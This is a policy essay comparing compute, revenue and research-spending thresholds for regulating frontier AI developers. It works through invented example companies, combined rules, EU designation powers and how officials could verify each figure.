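The share of compute spending that goes to research would be a poor way to choose which companies to regulate, because it doesn't depend on a company's size. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A start-up that spent 95 percent of a $20 million bill on research over the same months would have a higher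 share, but Anthropic would have spent over 200 times as much on research. Multiplying the share by the total bill gives a company's spending on research compute, which would make a better threshold than either number alone.

### Four developers under three tests

The following comparison uses invented figures for four developers. Suppose lawmakers want to cover any developer whose best model matches what the reference developer can train with 10^26 FLOP.

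| Developer | Efficiency | Largest run (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: efficient and rich | 3 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| B: inefficient and rich | 0.5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| C: efficient and small | 10 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $20 million | $150 million |
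| D: open-weight subsidiary abroad | 6 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $50 million (parent company: $80 billion) | $400 million |

The law should cover A, C and D. B's best model falls a little short.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Swept in | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Swept in | Missed | Covered only if the parent's revenue counts |
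| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Swept in | Missed | Covered only if the parent spends enough on AI elsewhere |

The compute threshold misclassifies all four because the example includes only hard cases. It would classify most developers correctly, since most are far above or far below it.

Both company tests correct the mistake about A, the developer that resembles Anthropic's account of itself. They don't help with B, because a company that wastes money still has a large budget, or with C, whose whole advantage is that it needs little money.

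Each company test also introduces its own errors. A test based only on revenue would cover a supermarket chain that trains a small model to predict its stock levels, which is partly why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against general company measures. A revenue test would also miss a start-up that has trained a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model but has nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would exclude the supermarket but could still miss the start-up, because a training run of that size costs far less than $1 billion.

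How a law treats D depends on what it says about parent companies. An open-weight lab may earn very little because it gives its models away, even if millions use them. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so it would treat D as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan think similar rules would stop a developer from splitting into several firms to stay under a spending threshold. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that a split would be obvious. A small independent lab abroad is harder to cover. The California report gives DeepSeek as its example of an important developer that a company test could miss.

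### Why research spending captures some of the efficiency gap

Developers usually become more efficient by running experiments, and experiments cost money. A company that trains its models with little compute may therefore still have a large research budget.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt devised:

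rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose companies P and Q start out equally efficient, have equally good researchers and each spend $200 million a year on compute. P spends $160 million on its final training run and $40 million on experiments, while Q does the reverse. At 2024 prices, P's final run uses 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and Q's uses 5.7 × 10^25, so only P crosses the American threshold.

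Q has four times as much research compute, so its methods improve 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. If P becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, Q becomes about 5.5 times as efficient. After 21 months, Q is four times as efficient as P and can match P's model with a quarter of the training compute. Q still falls below the compute threshold, but any threshold on total spending applies equally to both companies.

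The exponents are rough, but Tadepalli notes that the argument doesn't depend on this exact equation. Tadepalli applies the same idea to Anthropic and concludes that, after adjusting for growth in research compute, AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration. METR's estimate is 80 percent. If Tadepalli is right, research compute is a better sign of a developer's future efficiency than METR's estimate implies.

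#### Where this breaks down

The formula assumes that a company makes its own discoveries, but an imitator doesn't pay for the experiments that failed. If a developer bought 10 billion tokens of a leading model's answers at $10 per million (invented figures), the training data would cost $100,000. Developer C may have become ten times as efficient in this way, or by reading DeepSeek's papers, and its research budget would not show this.

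Companies with equal budgets also get different results. In the survey of American factories by Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, research spending accounted for only about a fifth of the productivity gap between the best and worst plants. AI developers with equal budgets will probably differ to some extent too, since some research teams choose better experiments than others. Salaries also vary between countries, so $400 million may buy much more research in one place than in another.

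A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If shared progress makes training 2.5 times as efficient each year, results that need $1 billion now will need about $400 million next year and $160 million the year after, even if chips don't get cheaper. Developers like C will then become more common.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. They write that a law for large developers will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate smaller ones. They would still want the law, because they expect the most advanced models to pose dangers that weaker ones don't. They also recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

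### Combining the tests

A law that requires a developer to meet two tests will cover fewer harmless developers but miss more dangerous ones. If meeting either test is enough, the opposite happens. SB 53's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, so they don't apply to A, which earns ten times the revenue threshold but falls below the compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope this creates but warns that the fixed compute threshold will become outdated, which the revenue test does not prevent.

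| Combined rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Missed | Swept in | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Swept in | Missed | Covered only if the parent's revenue counts |
| 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Swept in | Missed | Covered only if the parent spends enough on AI elsewhere |
| 10^25 FLOP, then capability tests | Covered | Exempt after testing | Covered | Covered, if regulators can have it tested |

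The second rule is close to Anthropic's proposal. It brings in A, but C stays exempt, however capable its model is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings all of a company's activities under the law. This would work for a developer whose largest model is above the threshold and whose other strong models are below it, as may be true of Anthropic. It wouldn't cover A, which has never trained a model above the threshold.

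A compute filter followed by capability tests is the only rule in the table that could classify all four correctly, and it works here because all four train with more than 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would fall below the filter and go untested. The rule also imposes testing costs on small companies. If testing costs $2 million (an invented figure), C has to spend 1.3 percent of its research budget on it.

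The order of the two steps matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a company's duties begin only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. If the compute filter comes first, the company has to run the tests regardless of what it expects to find.

### Letting officials choose

When the European Commission decides whether to designate an individual model, Annex XIII of the AI Act lets it consider the model's size, data, capability and reach, as well as the cost, duration and energy use of its training. The annex sets no formula for weighing these factors. Because the Commission can consider test results directly, it can designate an efficient model without knowing how its developer made it efficient.

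All four invented developers exceed Europe's compute threshold, so the Commission wouldn't need this power to reach them. If California had it alongside its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, officials could designate the best models of A, C and D one at a time, but they would first have to notice those models. Alerts from scientists, which the EU relies on, should work fairly well for open-weight models that anyone can test, and less well for a small company's closed model. By the time officials designate D's model, D will also have published its parameters, and people will have copies that no regulator can recall.

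Designation leaves developers less certain about their duties than a numerical threshold does, but published criteria limit the uncertainty. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that works on AI policy, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Without knowing the criteria, a developer couldn't tell in advance whether its next model was likely to be held back, or prepare a case for releasing it.

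### What officials would need to check

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against letting companies decide whether a law applies to them. A New York City law on hiring algorithms let companies make that decision, and researchers who looked for the required disclosures found very few.

Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Research spending is harder to check. Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute spending because it was preparing to sell shares, and Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at only three AI companies. Even for Anthropic, Epoch had to rely partly on press reports and couldn't separate out staff costs. A regulator could demand the accounts but would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers work with the "express or foreseeable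 aim" of matching the range of human thinking, and lawyers could argue at length about whether research on self-driving cars qualifies.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Checking how a company uses its compute is harder than counting its chips. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs each job's user, chip type and data, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sorts the jobs into research and other uses. An outside auditor then checks the result. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, and that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would make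 such an audit easier.

Capability tests require the most government capacity. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they report. It says California has to decide early which companies to cover and needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state can check a developer's revenue much more reliably than a claim that a model is harmless.
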